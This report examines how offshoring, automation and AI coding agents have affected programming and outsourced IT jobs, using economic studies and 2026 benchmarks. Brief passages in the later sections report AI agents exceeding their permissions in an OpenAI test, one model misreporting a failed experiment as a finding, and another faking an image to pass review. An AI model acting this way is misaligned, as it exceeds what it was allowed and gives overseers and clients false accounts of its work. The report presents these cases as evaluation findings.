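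Offshoring was large enough to explain the loss of American programming jobs since 2000, as India's software workforce was more than twice the number of jobs lost by 2004. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected programming to lag even before the offshoring boom began. Its *Projected employment growth in information technology occupations, 1996-2006* forecast that the number of programmers would grow by 23% over the decade and the number of computer engineers by 109%. The Bureau's current guide attributes the continuing decline in programmers to automation and to the transfer of harder programming tasks to developers.

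Tambe and Hitt came closest to isolating the effect of offshoring inside American companies. They combined data on companies' offshore operations with data on their IT staff, and looked at "tradable" occupations, which need little personal contact or hands-on work in the United States. *Now I.T.'s "Personal"* (2010) reports that relative demand for these workers fell by about 8% over a decade in firms that offshored and rose by about 3% in other firms. Hourly workers were more likely than full-time staff to hold tradable jobs. The published version, *Now IT's personal* (2012), specifies that this offshoring was through captive centres, the offices now called global capability centres.

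This is good evidence that companies sent some kinds of IT work abroad and kept others. The gap of about 11% may partly reflect other differences between companies that open an office in Bangalore and those that don't, and it omits work that went to outside suppliers. Still, it is much smaller than the 26% fall in American programming jobs between 2000 and 2007. Unless outsourcing to suppliers had a much larger effect than companies' own offices abroad did, offshoring was only one reason for that fall.

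Technology also had a larger effect than relocation in research on whole economies. Reijnders and de Vries (2017), in *Technology, Offshoring and the Rise of Non-Routine Jobs*, followed employment in 40 countries from 1999 to 2007 by tracing everyone who contributes to a finished product, wherever they work. If robots replace some of the routine workers who help make a car assembled in Germany, the number of routine jobs in the car's whole supply chain falls, and the economists count this as technological change. If the number stays the same but jobs move from Germany to Poland, they count it as relocation. Technological change shifted employment towards non-routine work in every country. Relocation did the same in rich countries, but much less.

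Reijnders and de Vries contrast this with earlier work on western Europe by Maarten Goos and colleagues, which found a significant effect of technology and none from offshoring. They suspect the results differ because Goos and colleagues measured which jobs could move abroad, while their own study measured which jobs did. That would also explain part of the gap between Blinder's alarming totals and the small losses that followed.

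Neither study settles the question for software. Reijnders and de Vries sort all workers into eleven broad groups, which are too coarse to separate coders from designers, and their category of technological change covers far more than programming tools. No one has cleanly measured how many programming jobs disappeared because better languages and ready-made code libraries let developers write programs themselves.

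### Coding shrank and the profession grew

The job losses of the 2000s fell mainly on one type of task, coding to someone else's specification. That occupation became much smaller in the United States, while work that combined coding with design added more jobs than were lost. This fits the view of another economist, Edward Leamer, better than Blinder's. Leamer expected simple, codifiable tasks to go abroad and creative work that depends on relationships to stay. Both views are consistent with the decline in programmers, but Blinder rated software engineers as more exposed to offshoring than factory workers, and the number of software engineers grew.

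For *India's Outsourcing Industry and the Offshoring of Skilled Services Work*, Norlander, Erickson and colleagues (2015) interviewed thirteen people at American companies and an Indian supplier. The Americans generally considered the work they sent abroad routine. One health care executive said that good offshore firms would program what they were told "with a very high level of accuracy", which forced the executive's own company to be much clearer about its requirements. Writing those requirements is developers' work, so sending code to India may have created some demand for developers at home. This resembles the productivity gain in Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's trade-in-tasks model, although the interviews are too few to measure it.

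Pay moved the same way as jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, software engineers earned about 16% more on average than programmers. By May 2025 developers earned 41% more, $148,100 against $105,170. Consumer prices rose by about 80% over that period, so programmers' average pay fell in real terms, while developers' rose. Some of this may again be relabelling, since the best-paid programmers were probably the most likely to become "developers".

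The number of jobs in an occupation can recover even if the workers who lost theirs do not. *Endangered species* (Francis, 2004), an article in the Christian Science Monitor, describes a Sphere Institute study of a million workers in California. Nearly a quarter of the state's technology workers had taken jobs outside technology since the crash, often for less money. Another 28% had dropped off the state's payrolls because they had moved away, lost their jobs or started working for themselves. Software workers did especially badly. The study doesn't separate the effects of offshoring from those of the crash, and it stops before the recovery, but it suggests that many of the new developer jobs went to people other than those who had lost the old programming jobs.

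## Did automation shrink offshore work before generative AI?

Some of the coding that American programmers lost in the 2000s went to people abroad. If machines later take over the work that clients can specify for a distant worker, they should have begun replacing offshore workers well before generative AI. Factories in rich countries were installing industrial robots from the 1990s, and in the 2010s Indian IT suppliers bought or built software to do their most repetitive work. Economists have measured automation's effect on offshore work much more carefully in manufacturing than in IT, partly because customs offices record goods that cross a border.

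### Robots and factories abroad

Since 1965 Mexico has exempted export factories called maquiladoras from tariffs on imported parts. American companies send them components to assemble and bring the finished goods back. Maquiladoras employed 4% of Mexico's manufacturing workers in 1980 and 28% in 2002, but the number of export factories per million people fell steadily from the early 2000s.

In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) tested whether American robots contributed to the decline by comparing local labour markets across Mexico between 1990 and 2015. A place counts as exposed if its export workers were in industries that already relied on Mexican imports and in which American factories later installed many robots. American companies might have bought robots because of problems in Mexico, so Faber used robot numbers in other countries to predict those in the United States.

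The share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less in places with average exposure than in places with none. Across Mexico, that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs. Machine operators with little education lost the most, and exports to the United States also fell. This is good evidence that machines in a rich country can take work from people abroad. But much of that work may never have reached Mexico, because the estimate also includes production that would have moved there if robots had not made it cheaper to keep in the United States.

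A second study of the same two countries found a smaller effect on workers. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* uses data on Mexican exports by municipality from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase in those years, cut the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Total wage employment in the exposed municipalities didn't change.

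Robots are also a small part of automation. Hidalgo and Micco (2024), in *Computerization, Offshoring and Trade*, cite an estimate that companies spent about €11 per worker a year on robots between 1993 and 2016, compared with €1,722 on software and data. They therefore studied computers and software, along with six rich countries' imports from 167 developing countries in 88 product sectors from 1995 to 2018.

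Over the whole period, imports of goods that depend on routine work grew more slowly than other imports, although the two grew at about the same rate between 2010 and 2016. On average, import growth was about 1.2 percentage points a year lower for a sector one standard deviation more routine than average. The gap was larger where rich-country industries had invested more in computers. Until 2001, a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's computer and software capital raised imports of goods that are easy to make abroad by 18% relative to the average sector, probably because computers made distant factories easier to manage. Between 2002 and 2018, the same rise cut imports of these goods by 9%.

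That rise and fall looks like the predicted cycle. But if being easy to offshore made routine work more likely to be automated, imports should have fallen most in sectors that were both routine and easy to offshore. Hidalgo and Micco found no extra fall in those sectors. In their data, imports of routine goods also fell relative to imports of other goods from the start, without rising first, although companies may have moved that production abroad before 1995.

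### The Spanish exception

Other studies find that robots increase trade with poorer countries. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) found in *Robots, Tasks and Trade* that rich-country industries with more robots imported more from less developed countries, though Faber notes that this result doesn't hold when the United States is studied alone.

The most detailed contrary evidence comes from *Automation, trade and multinational activity* (Stapleton and Webb, 2021), which used a yearly survey to follow about 1,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Companies that adopt robots are usually already larger and more productive, so simply comparing them with other companies would mislead. Stapleton and Webb instead used the text of robot patents to work out which jobs robots had become able to do, and so which companies had a new reason to buy them. Robots raised the value of companies' imports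 from lower-income countries and the number of offices and factories those companies owned there.

The effect of robots on offshoring depended on which came first. Companies that bought robots before importing heavily from poorer countries became more likely to import from them. In *Why automation in Spanish firms did not cause reshoring* (2020), Stapleton and Webb suggest that the savings from robots let these companies grow until they could afford the initial cost of setting up abroad. For companies that had offshored first, robots did not change the value of imports from poorer countries but reduced the share of all imports that came from them.

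The findings from Mexico and Spain therefore conflict less than they appear to. American manufacturers had sent a lot of work to Mexico before robots spread, so they are more like the Spanish companies that offshored before adopting robots. A survey of companies also misses part of the damage to offshore work. Stapleton and Webb point out that companies without robots may lose customers to those with them, and that in Spain the companies without robots bought a larger share of their imports from poorer countries.

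Evidence from the United States offers some support for this reading. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2021), in *Robots, Offshoring and Welfare*, compared 722 American local labour markets and found that robot imports reduced offshoring. Robots also eliminated fewer American manufacturing jobs in places whose industries had offshored more, presumably because some of the work robots took over had already gone abroad.

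Most large American buyers of software services had also offshored before they automated. If they behaved like the Spanish manufacturers that had done the same, their spending in India would stay steady while India's share of their total spending fell.

### The tools that reached IT suppliers

Between about 2012 and 2019, four technologies took over parts of the work that Indian suppliers did for their clients.

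| Technology | Work it took over | Work it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic process automation (RPA) | Copying invoice details from an email into an accounts program, or resetting a password | Invoices with missing details, and repairs to the robot when a screen changes |
| Automated testing | Repeating old tests after every change to a program | Deciding what to test, writing the scripts and finding out why a test failed |
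| Cloud computing | Installing, replacing and updating the client's own servers | Moving old systems to the cloud, configuring them and controlling the bill |
| Suppliers' own platforms | Watching for alarms, matching them to known faults and running the standard repair | Faults with no known cause, and changes to the code |

RPA is software that repeats rule-based clicks and data entry in existing programs. It appealed to outsourcers because it works through the same screens a clerk uses, so nobody has to rebuild the client's old systems. Automated testing lets testers write a script once and run it every night. Suppliers aimed their own platforms, such as TCS's Ignio, at monitoring and L1/L2 support.

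These three tools needed explicit instructions, so they could do only work that was routine in the sense of Autor, Levy and Murnane. Cloud computing instead removed the need for many of the client's own servers and eliminated the jobs of the people who looked after them.

RPA didn't usually send work back to the client's country. Suppliers were its largest adopters, according to HfS Research's *Automation to impact 750,000 low skilled Indian jobs* (2017). An Indian supplier could run the robots and keep a few people to handle exceptions, so paid hours fell but the contract stayed in India. Cloud computing hurt suppliers more because clients began paying Amazon or Microsoft for some of the work they had paid suppliers to do.

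### A forecast and its outcome

In July 2016 the American analyst firm HfS Research forecast that India's IT and back-office industry would lose 14% of its jobs by 2021. HfS's *Automation Impact* sorted workers into three skill levels, gave each level a growth rate, and assumed how much of its work automation would take and how soon. According to Tech Wire Asia, HfS expected low-skilled jobs, which follow set processes, to fall from 2.28 million in 2015 to 1.64 million in 2021. It expected jobs needing more skill to grow from 1.11 million to 1.27 million, according to domain-b's *Automation to reduce about 14% of IT sector jobs in India*. Many of the losses would be in back-office processing and IT support.

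HfS Research forecast that India would lose a larger share of its jobs overall than any other country it studied, including the United States (12%), because about two-thirds of India's jobs in the industry were low-skilled. Among low-skilled jobs, the United States would lose more, 33% compared with 28% in India, and the firm's 2017 update predicted that more of these jobs would disappear where wages were higher. For workers doing similar tasks, this is the opposite of what the cycle theory predicts, but it makes economic sense because a robot that costs the same everywhere saves more when it replaces a better-paid worker.

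Nasscom disagreed with the forecast. Its senior vice-president, Sangeeta Gupta, said the report might have missed jobs that new technologies were creating, The Siasat Daily reported. The slightly milder 2017 update forecast that low-skilled jobs would fall from 2.4 million in 2016 to 1.7 million in 2022, with a net loss of about 320,000 jobs, according to domain-b's *Automation to take away 7 lakh low-skilled IT jobs by 2022* (2017) (7 lakh is 700,000).

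Meanwhile, companies reported that automation had freed staff. In early 2016 Vishal Sikka, then chief executive of Infosys, told investors that automation had saved 1,100 jobs' worth of work in one quarter. In 2017 the company said it had "released" 11,000 of its 200,000 employees from repetitive tasks and redeployed them, according to MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI*. Infosys had a reason to count generously because it wanted investors to see it as a technology leader. Even if the number is right, it measures tasks that disappeared, not people who lost their jobs.

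The industry then grew. It directly employed 3.7 million people in 2015-16, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India that relied on Nasscom's estimate. By 2020-21 it employed 4.47 million, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Emerald's *Tech slump hits India's IT industry* (2023) quotes official data of 4.85 million for 2021-22, and Nasscom's *India set for the rising techade* (2022) estimated more than 5 million.

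| Forecast | Period | Change HfS Research expected | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 2015 to 2021 | −480,000 (−14%) | +770,000 (+21%) |
| September 2017 | 2016 to 2022 | −320,000 (about −10%) | at least +1,150,000 (+31%) |

The actual changes start from the financial year 2015-16. HfS Research's count for 2015 was about 300,000 lower than the government's, a gap far too small to explain the difference.

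These totals don't separate workers by skill, so low-skilled jobs could have shrunk while other jobs grew. But if low-skilled jobs had fallen to 1.64 million by 2021 as forecast, higher-skilled jobs would have had to reach 2.83 million, about two and a half times their 2015 number. HfS Research had expected them to grow by 14%. New graduates also made up most of the staff the industry added in 2021-22, according to IndBiz's *IT sector creates half a million jobs in FY22, surpasses earlier estimates* (2022). They may have been doing different work from earlier recruits, but suppliers were still hiring beginners in large numbers.

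### Why the jobs did not disappear

Jobs may have grown while tasks disappeared because clients ordered more work. The 11,000 employees Infosys had released were 5.5% of its staff. If a company automates that much of its work in a year and its clients order 10% more, it still needs 4% more people. HfS Research may have been roughly right about the tasks but wrong about how much new work clients would order. Cloud computing itself created some of that work, because clients needed their old systems moved.

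Automation also cut jobs more slowly than the tools' vendors had implied. In its 2017 update, HfS Research reported that barely half of customers were satisfied with RPA. Companies needed time to write the savings into their contracts, and a tool that saves each of ten clerks an hour a day doesn't remove a clerk until somebody reorganises the work. HfS Research expected the following five years to be manageable and the five after that to be much harder. ChatGPT was released around the start of that second period.

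Employment growth slowed from about 8% a year between 2010 and 2014, according to another answer to the Parliament of India, to about 6% in 2015-16 and an average of 3.9% a year over the next five years. If growth had stayed at 6%, the industry would have employed about 4.95 million people in 2020-21, some 480,000 more than it did. HfS Research had expected India to lose the same number of jobs, but the match is a coincidence.

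Automation may explain part of this shortfall, but the data can't show how much. The last of those years was the first of the pandemic, and adding a record net 450,000 or so people in 2021-22 closed only part of the gap. Revenue was also already growing faster than staff before RPA became common, at 13.2% a year between 2010 and 2014. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, a 2026 study of Indian IT firms, found that the wave of technology that began around 2016 had no effect on hiring.

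### What Indian job adverts show

The best causal evidence on AI and Indian office jobs in this period covers other industries. *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023) uses about 15.5 million service-sector adverts posted on India's largest jobs site between 2010 and 2019. Companies rarely publish what AI they use, so the economists treated adverts listing skills such as machine learning or speech recognition as a sign that the employer was adopting AI. The share of such adverts rose from 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019.

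An employer that is doing well may hire more AI specialists and more of its other staff at the same time, which would hide any job losses. To get around this, the study used each office's mix of occupations in 2010–12 and the text of AI patents to measure how many of those occupations' tasks AI could later do. It then compared job adverts from 2010–12 with those from 2017–19 at about 22,000 offices. Offices whose staff did work that AI could later do began hiring AI specialists sooner, for reasons that presumably had little to do with how well the business was doing.

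Where adverts for AI skills grew 1% faster, adverts for all other jobs grew 3.6 percentage points more slowly. The figure is this large because few offices advertised for AI skills at all, so a small rise in those adverts reflects a large difference in exposure to AI. An office one standard deviation more exposed posted about 1.9% more AI adverts, which implies about 7 points less growth in its other adverts. For comparison, the median office's adverts grew by about 25%. In a later presentation of the study, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2024) instead measured whether an office had adopted AI at all, and found that a 1% rise in the predicted probability of adoption cut the growth of other adverts by 8.1 points.

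The losses fell on higher-skilled workers, the opposite of the group HfS Research had worried about. For the same 1% rise in AI adverts, growth in adverts fell by 12.2 points for managers and 6.2 points for professionals, while adverts for clerks grew slightly faster. Demand weakened for work that involved analysing, predicting and describing, but not for routine work. Machine learning seems to have reduced demand for judgement more than for work that follows written procedures, which supports Ide and Talamàs's view that AI automates unwritten know-how.

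The study can't show what happened to outsourced programmers. It leaves out IT companies because they produce AI as well as use it. Together with education, telecoms and internet companies, they account for about a third of the adverts. The study also depends on the assumption that, after controls for city, industry and size, offices with more exposed staff didn't cut back for some other reason. It counts adverts only at offices that existed throughout the decade, so it misses new companies. Across whole districts, the economists found no significant effect on total hiring or employment.

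The adverts also show an early attempt to automate one heavily offshored task. Call centres and back-office suppliers briefly advertised for speech-recognition skills in the early years of the data, then largely stopped. The adverts don't include a reason, but the software of the time probably couldn't handle callers, who don't follow a script as agents do. In 2016 HfS Research still expected the Philippines to gain 8% more service workers because it relied so heavily on telephone support.

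### Tasks, firms and industries

The idea that work sent offshore is automated next holds best for single tasks with a written procedure and an easily checked result. Password resets and repeated tests are examples, and suppliers had tools for both by the end of the decade. The number of hours those tools saved is uncertain because most of the figures come from the suppliers.

Automation reduces offshoring less consistently at the level of individual firms. A manufacturer that automates before it offshores may send more work abroad, while one that has already offshored may buy a smaller share of its inputs there. Suppliers that automated their own work usually had other contracts for the people this freed up.

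The evidence on whole industries differs between Mexico and India, most likely because the two countries sold different things. A Mexican assembly plant sells one stage of production, so a robot that does the same stage in Ohio competes with the whole plant. An Indian supplier sells its workers' time and can assign them to whatever the client wants next. This protects the supplier as long as clients keep finding new work that people can do and the tools can't.

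In the 2010s, programming was still that kind of work. RPA, test scripts and monitoring platforms took over tasks around the code, but none of them could write a program from a specification. The decade's evidence about the cycle therefore comes from testers, support staff and clerks, with almost none from programmers.

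## Which outsourced software tasks can AI now do?

AI coding agents can now turn a written specification into a working program. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results until it finishes or fails. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hands-on review in a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's model can deploy and debug entire systems for less than $6 an hour. The supplier in the earlier example bills its juniors at $20 an hour. But the reviewers were enthusiasts and didn't measure how much of the model's work needed correcting, which often matters more than the price.

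### Why automatically checkable work goes first

AI is better suited to software tasks when a program can check the results, and reconstructing the source code of old video games is one such task. Studios sell games as machine code and keep the source code. Hobbyists have long reconstructed it by studying the finished game, which used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026 they were using AI to do it, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The work suits AI agents because software can compare the result with the original, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can write some code, compile it, look at the differences and try again, making a thousand wrong guesses overnight without taking up anyone's time.

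In the earlier cost comparison, the client paid a person for v hours of checking. An automatic check brings v close to zero, so the task costs little more than running the AI. Work that can be checked automatically is also better training material. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which describes a set of coding tests, points out that many automatic checks on one program give a model frequent feedback in reinforcement learning, training that adjusts a model based on scores for its attempts. AI therefore probably improves fastest at the work that needs the least human checking.

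AI has generally done better on outsourced tasks where more of the right answer is known before the work starts. When a company moves an old program to a new language, the old program shows what nearly every output should be. A programmer fixing a bug can write a test that fails until the fix works. A specification for a new program covers only what its author thought of, and when a client is still working out what it wants, there is nothing to check the work against.

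### Moving old code to new languages and platforms

According to CodingFleet (2026), a site that offers access to AI models, the American payments company Stripe used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to carry out a migration across 50 million lines of code in one day, work that would have taken a full team more than two months. The story was used to promote the model's launch. It also compares the AI's running time with an estimate of human labour, so it doesn't show how many hours Stripe's engineers spent preparing the migration and reviewing the result.

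*Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three Google developers carried out over twelve months. AI generated 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Time probably fell by less than AI's share of the code because people still had to review the changes and handle the cases the AI got wrong.

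Airbnb has less reason to promote AI, since it doesn't sell coding tools. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (2025), its engineers report converting nearly 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks, a job they estimated would take a year and a half by hand. A script ran each file through a series of automatic checks and returned any errors to the AI. In four hours, 75% of the files passed. Four days of improving the instructions raised that to 97%, and engineers finished the last hundred or so files themselves.

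Both projects used models that are now far behind the best, so today's savings should be larger. But the savings are based on estimates of how long people would have taken, and some migrations would never have happened without AI, so they take no work away from outsourcers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" that the company's engineers completed with the new models.

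People still decide whether a migration is worth the risk, and they run the old and new systems side by side before switching over. Conversion, the part AI does best, also employs the most people, which is a problem for suppliers. Cloud migrations also helped keep Indian staff busy in the 2010s.

### Writing code to a specification

Two benchmarks from 2026 have AI build whole programs. In the first, described in *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), the AI has to recreate 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. They include file-compression tools, cryptography software and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each recreated program must produce exactly the same output as the original, even on tests the AI never sees. According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Claude Opus 4.7 led in mid-2026 with a score of 56%, and every model failed on the most complex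 programs. An AI worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600.

Some of these programs are open source, so their code may have been in a model's training data. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built MirrorCode with the evaluator METR, screened for memorisation. AI rebuilt several programs that it showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that it apparently had. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't explain most of the results.

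ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is harder. It asks a model to recreate 200 programs, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite. The model can read each program's documentation and run the original, but can't see its code. A recreated program counts as a failure if it fails even one test out of hundreds. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed 18.5% of the programs, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). The low score partly reflects this strict standard and the six-hour time limit.

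Vetto describes a study in which four leading AI agents working on ProgramBench spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to find out what it did, because the documentation left out much of the behaviour they had to reproduce. An outsourced programmer with an incomplete specification has to email the client and wait for an answer. An AI agent writing new software has the same problem, because there is no original program to experiment on.

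Most outsourced coding tasks are much smaller than building a database. Current agents can easily write a single screen or module when given a clear description and tests. Westby, Modestino and Cheng found in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (2026) that American companies have advertised fewer junior jobs relative to senior ones since ChatGPT appeared, though vacancies alone can't show that AI is doing the work.

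### Fixing bugs

The usual test of bug fixing is SWE-bench, which gives the AI an open-source project and a real reported problem, then runs tests to see whether the repair works. In scores from June 2026, CodingFleet lists Fable 5 at 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people checked for fairness, and at 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Laboratories now also report results on harder coding tests. Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on one of these, FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

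OpenAI's SWE-Lancer is closer to outsourcing because it consists of jobs that clients paid for. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature. In the coding jobs, the AI changes the program, and automated tests then check it by simulating a customer's actions. In the management jobs, the AI reads several freelancers' proposals and must pick the one that the client's manager chose.

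When the test launched in February 2025, the best model completed 26% of the coding jobs in its public part and chose the right proposal in 45% of the management jobs. Those scores are now out of date, but the test's design still shows that clients were already buying bug fixes in a form that software could check.

Real maintenance contracts include many bug reports that a test can't settle. If an insurance clerk complains that the claims total "looks wrong", someone must first find out whether the program or the clerk is wrong. Fixing the program may also break another department's spreadsheet that the supplier doesn't know about. AI agents can investigate both problems, but only if they have access to the data and the other department's files.

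### Writing and running tests

Software was already running repeated tests in the 2010s. AI can now also write tests in bulk, but someone still has to control their quality. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests after exploring the original programs, and the benchmark's builders kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. Vetto then made a smaller version of the benchmark with extra safeguards against duplicate tests and tests that an AI could cheat.

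A tester with no original program to compare against has to work out the right answer from the specification. An AI that misreads a requirement may write the wrong code and then a test that the code passes. Companies have long hired separate testers partly to avoid this, and a separate AI can do at least some of the same job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents rarely review their own work critically, and that adding a second agent to review each delivery improved the results.

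Most evidence on how well AI can do manual testing, which means clicking through a program and noting what goes wrong, comes from vendors. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can check websites for faults and install and try out software. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well AI operates a computer through the screen. People still decide which failures would hurt the client most and whether the software is ready to release.

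### L1/L2 support

There is strong evidence that AI helps support staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents for a business-software company, most of them in the Philippines. Agents who received an AI tool that suggested replies resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The study can't show how well current AI would do without the agents, because the tool only advised them and its underlying model is now several generations old.

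Recent models can carry out tasks as well as give advice. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, the best score in Anthropic's comparison is 53.9%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A helpdesk couldn't leave software that fails nearly half the time unsupervised, although these workflows may be harder than resetting passwords. It could let the AI handle requests where success is easy to confirm, such as restoring a user's login, and pass the rest to a person. The manager in Hangzhou expected this kind of switching between AI and people to cost too much.

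Second-line support may suit AI better than might be expected from its longer instructions. Diagnosing a server fault means reading logs and trying known remedies, and the monitoring system can confirm when the fault is fixed. But a wrong command on a live server can do more damage than a wrong answer on the phone.

### Connecting software to the client's systems

Integration means making new software work with the client's existing systems, for example connecting a claims system to a payment provider and a 30-year-old customer database. Agents write the connecting code easily. The difficulties are undocumented data, permissions that several departments control, and faults that appear only with real transactions. Latent.Space's reviewers watched Astra deploy and debug whole systems, but the reviewers controlled those systems themselves.

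Clients also need to trust an agent with access to their systems. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their permissions when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one test by the company that sells the model. A bank would want more evidence before letting an agent change its payment system without a person approving each step. Outsourcing contracts also give the client a supplier to hold responsible when something breaks.

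### Finding out what the client wants

Consultants and senior engineers gather requirements by asking what the client needs, noticing when two departments want different things and deciding what to leave out. Benchmarks rarely test this work because they have to give the AI a brief to work from. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can take on large, loosely defined problems, but no score measures how well any model interviews a client.

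The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own employees' work and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

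In one case, Astra planned an experiment on other AI models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. An agent that carries out a client's mistaken request without questioning it would produce a similar result. The next month, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in a follow-up article for the organisation.

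Epoch removed one simple task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. It now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Whole freelance jobs

Clients buy finished jobs more often than single tasks. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures the share of such jobs that AI can complete. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%. Fable 5.2 now scores 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

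Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects, selected from 550 collected from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's written brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. On average, the freelancers earned about $22 an hour. Expert reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and pass it if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

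The 41.3% figure is probably too low for software, because many of the projects are for 3D models, architectural drawings, video or audio, and the Center for AI Safety lists coding among the jobs that current models finish in minutes. But the benchmark excludes projects that required direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could replace a profession.

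The RLI also shows that checking still takes a lot of human work when no automatic test exists. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human reviewers had passed 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model the picture was supposed to show.

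Suppose a client lets AI try each job first and hires a freelancer only if the AI fails. The average RLI project costs $633, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per attempt.

| Share of jobs AI completes | Average saving on freelancers | Left after a $150 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (July 2026) | $100 | −$50 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $261 | $111 |

At the July score, the client would lose money on the average project even if checking were free. At the November score, it would have $111 to spend on checking, enough for about an hour of a programmer's time at $100 an hour or nearly four hours at $30. Many attempts would cost less than $150, so AI may pay off sooner than this. But on a $200 job, the November saving is only $83, and AI would have to be much cheaper to be worth trying. These calculations assume that AI is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive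 jobs, which is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that its success rate didn't fall as jobs got longer. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork of demand for freelancers, found that clients' behaviour has begun to change too.

### Where people delegate and where they supervise

Experienced users of coding agents hand over longer stretches of work but keep watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving every action, they stepped in when something looked wrong.

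*OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. The figure counts the agents' effort, including any work that people later discarded. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting a high number, and its engineers know the tools unusually well. Still, a person can't read three days of work in one day, so anyone who supervises that much must rely on tests and read only part of the code.

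This changes which outsourced jobs are at risk. An offshore junior who writes code from a description does the work that developers now most readily delegate to AI. A tester who decides what to check, or an engineer who knows why a client's system behaves oddly, does more of the work that developers keep for themselves. But one person supervising several agents can replace several juniors, so the supervising jobs can survive while a team shrinks.

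### The tasks in order

The table ranks the seven tasks by how strong the evidence is that AI can replace the people who do them, strongest first.

| Task | Evidence that AI can replace people | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving old code | Strong. Airbnb and Google finished real projects in far less time than they estimated for manual work | Plan the move, fix the last few per cent, switch over |
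| Fixing bugs | Strong where a test can reproduce the fault. Fable 5 repaired 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Decide whether a vague complaint is a bug, and what else a repair might break |
| Writing code to a specification | Strong for small, clear pieces and mixed for whole programs, where Opus 5.5 completed 18.5% of ProgramBench | Fill gaps in the specification and review important code |
| Writing and running tests | Good where an original program exists, otherwise mostly vendors' claims | Choose what to test and approve the release |
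| L1/L2 support | Good for helping staff, thin for replacing them | Handle unclear requests and risky repairs |
| Integration | Weak. Reviewers have seen agents deploy whole systems, but only systems they controlled | Obtain access, deal with undocumented data, take responsibility |
| Gathering requirements | Very weak. Benchmarks supply the brief in advance | Nearly all of it, with AI taking notes and drafting |

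## What happened to freelancers who sell software work across borders?

Freelance platforms are the earliest test of whether AI takes work from programmers abroad, because clients there could stop hiring as soon as they thought AI could do a small programming job. A client that hires a freelancer in Lahore to repair its online shop can stop after a week, with no notice period or severance, while a client that buys maintenance from an Indian IT services firm usually commits for years.

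### Why platforms show effects early

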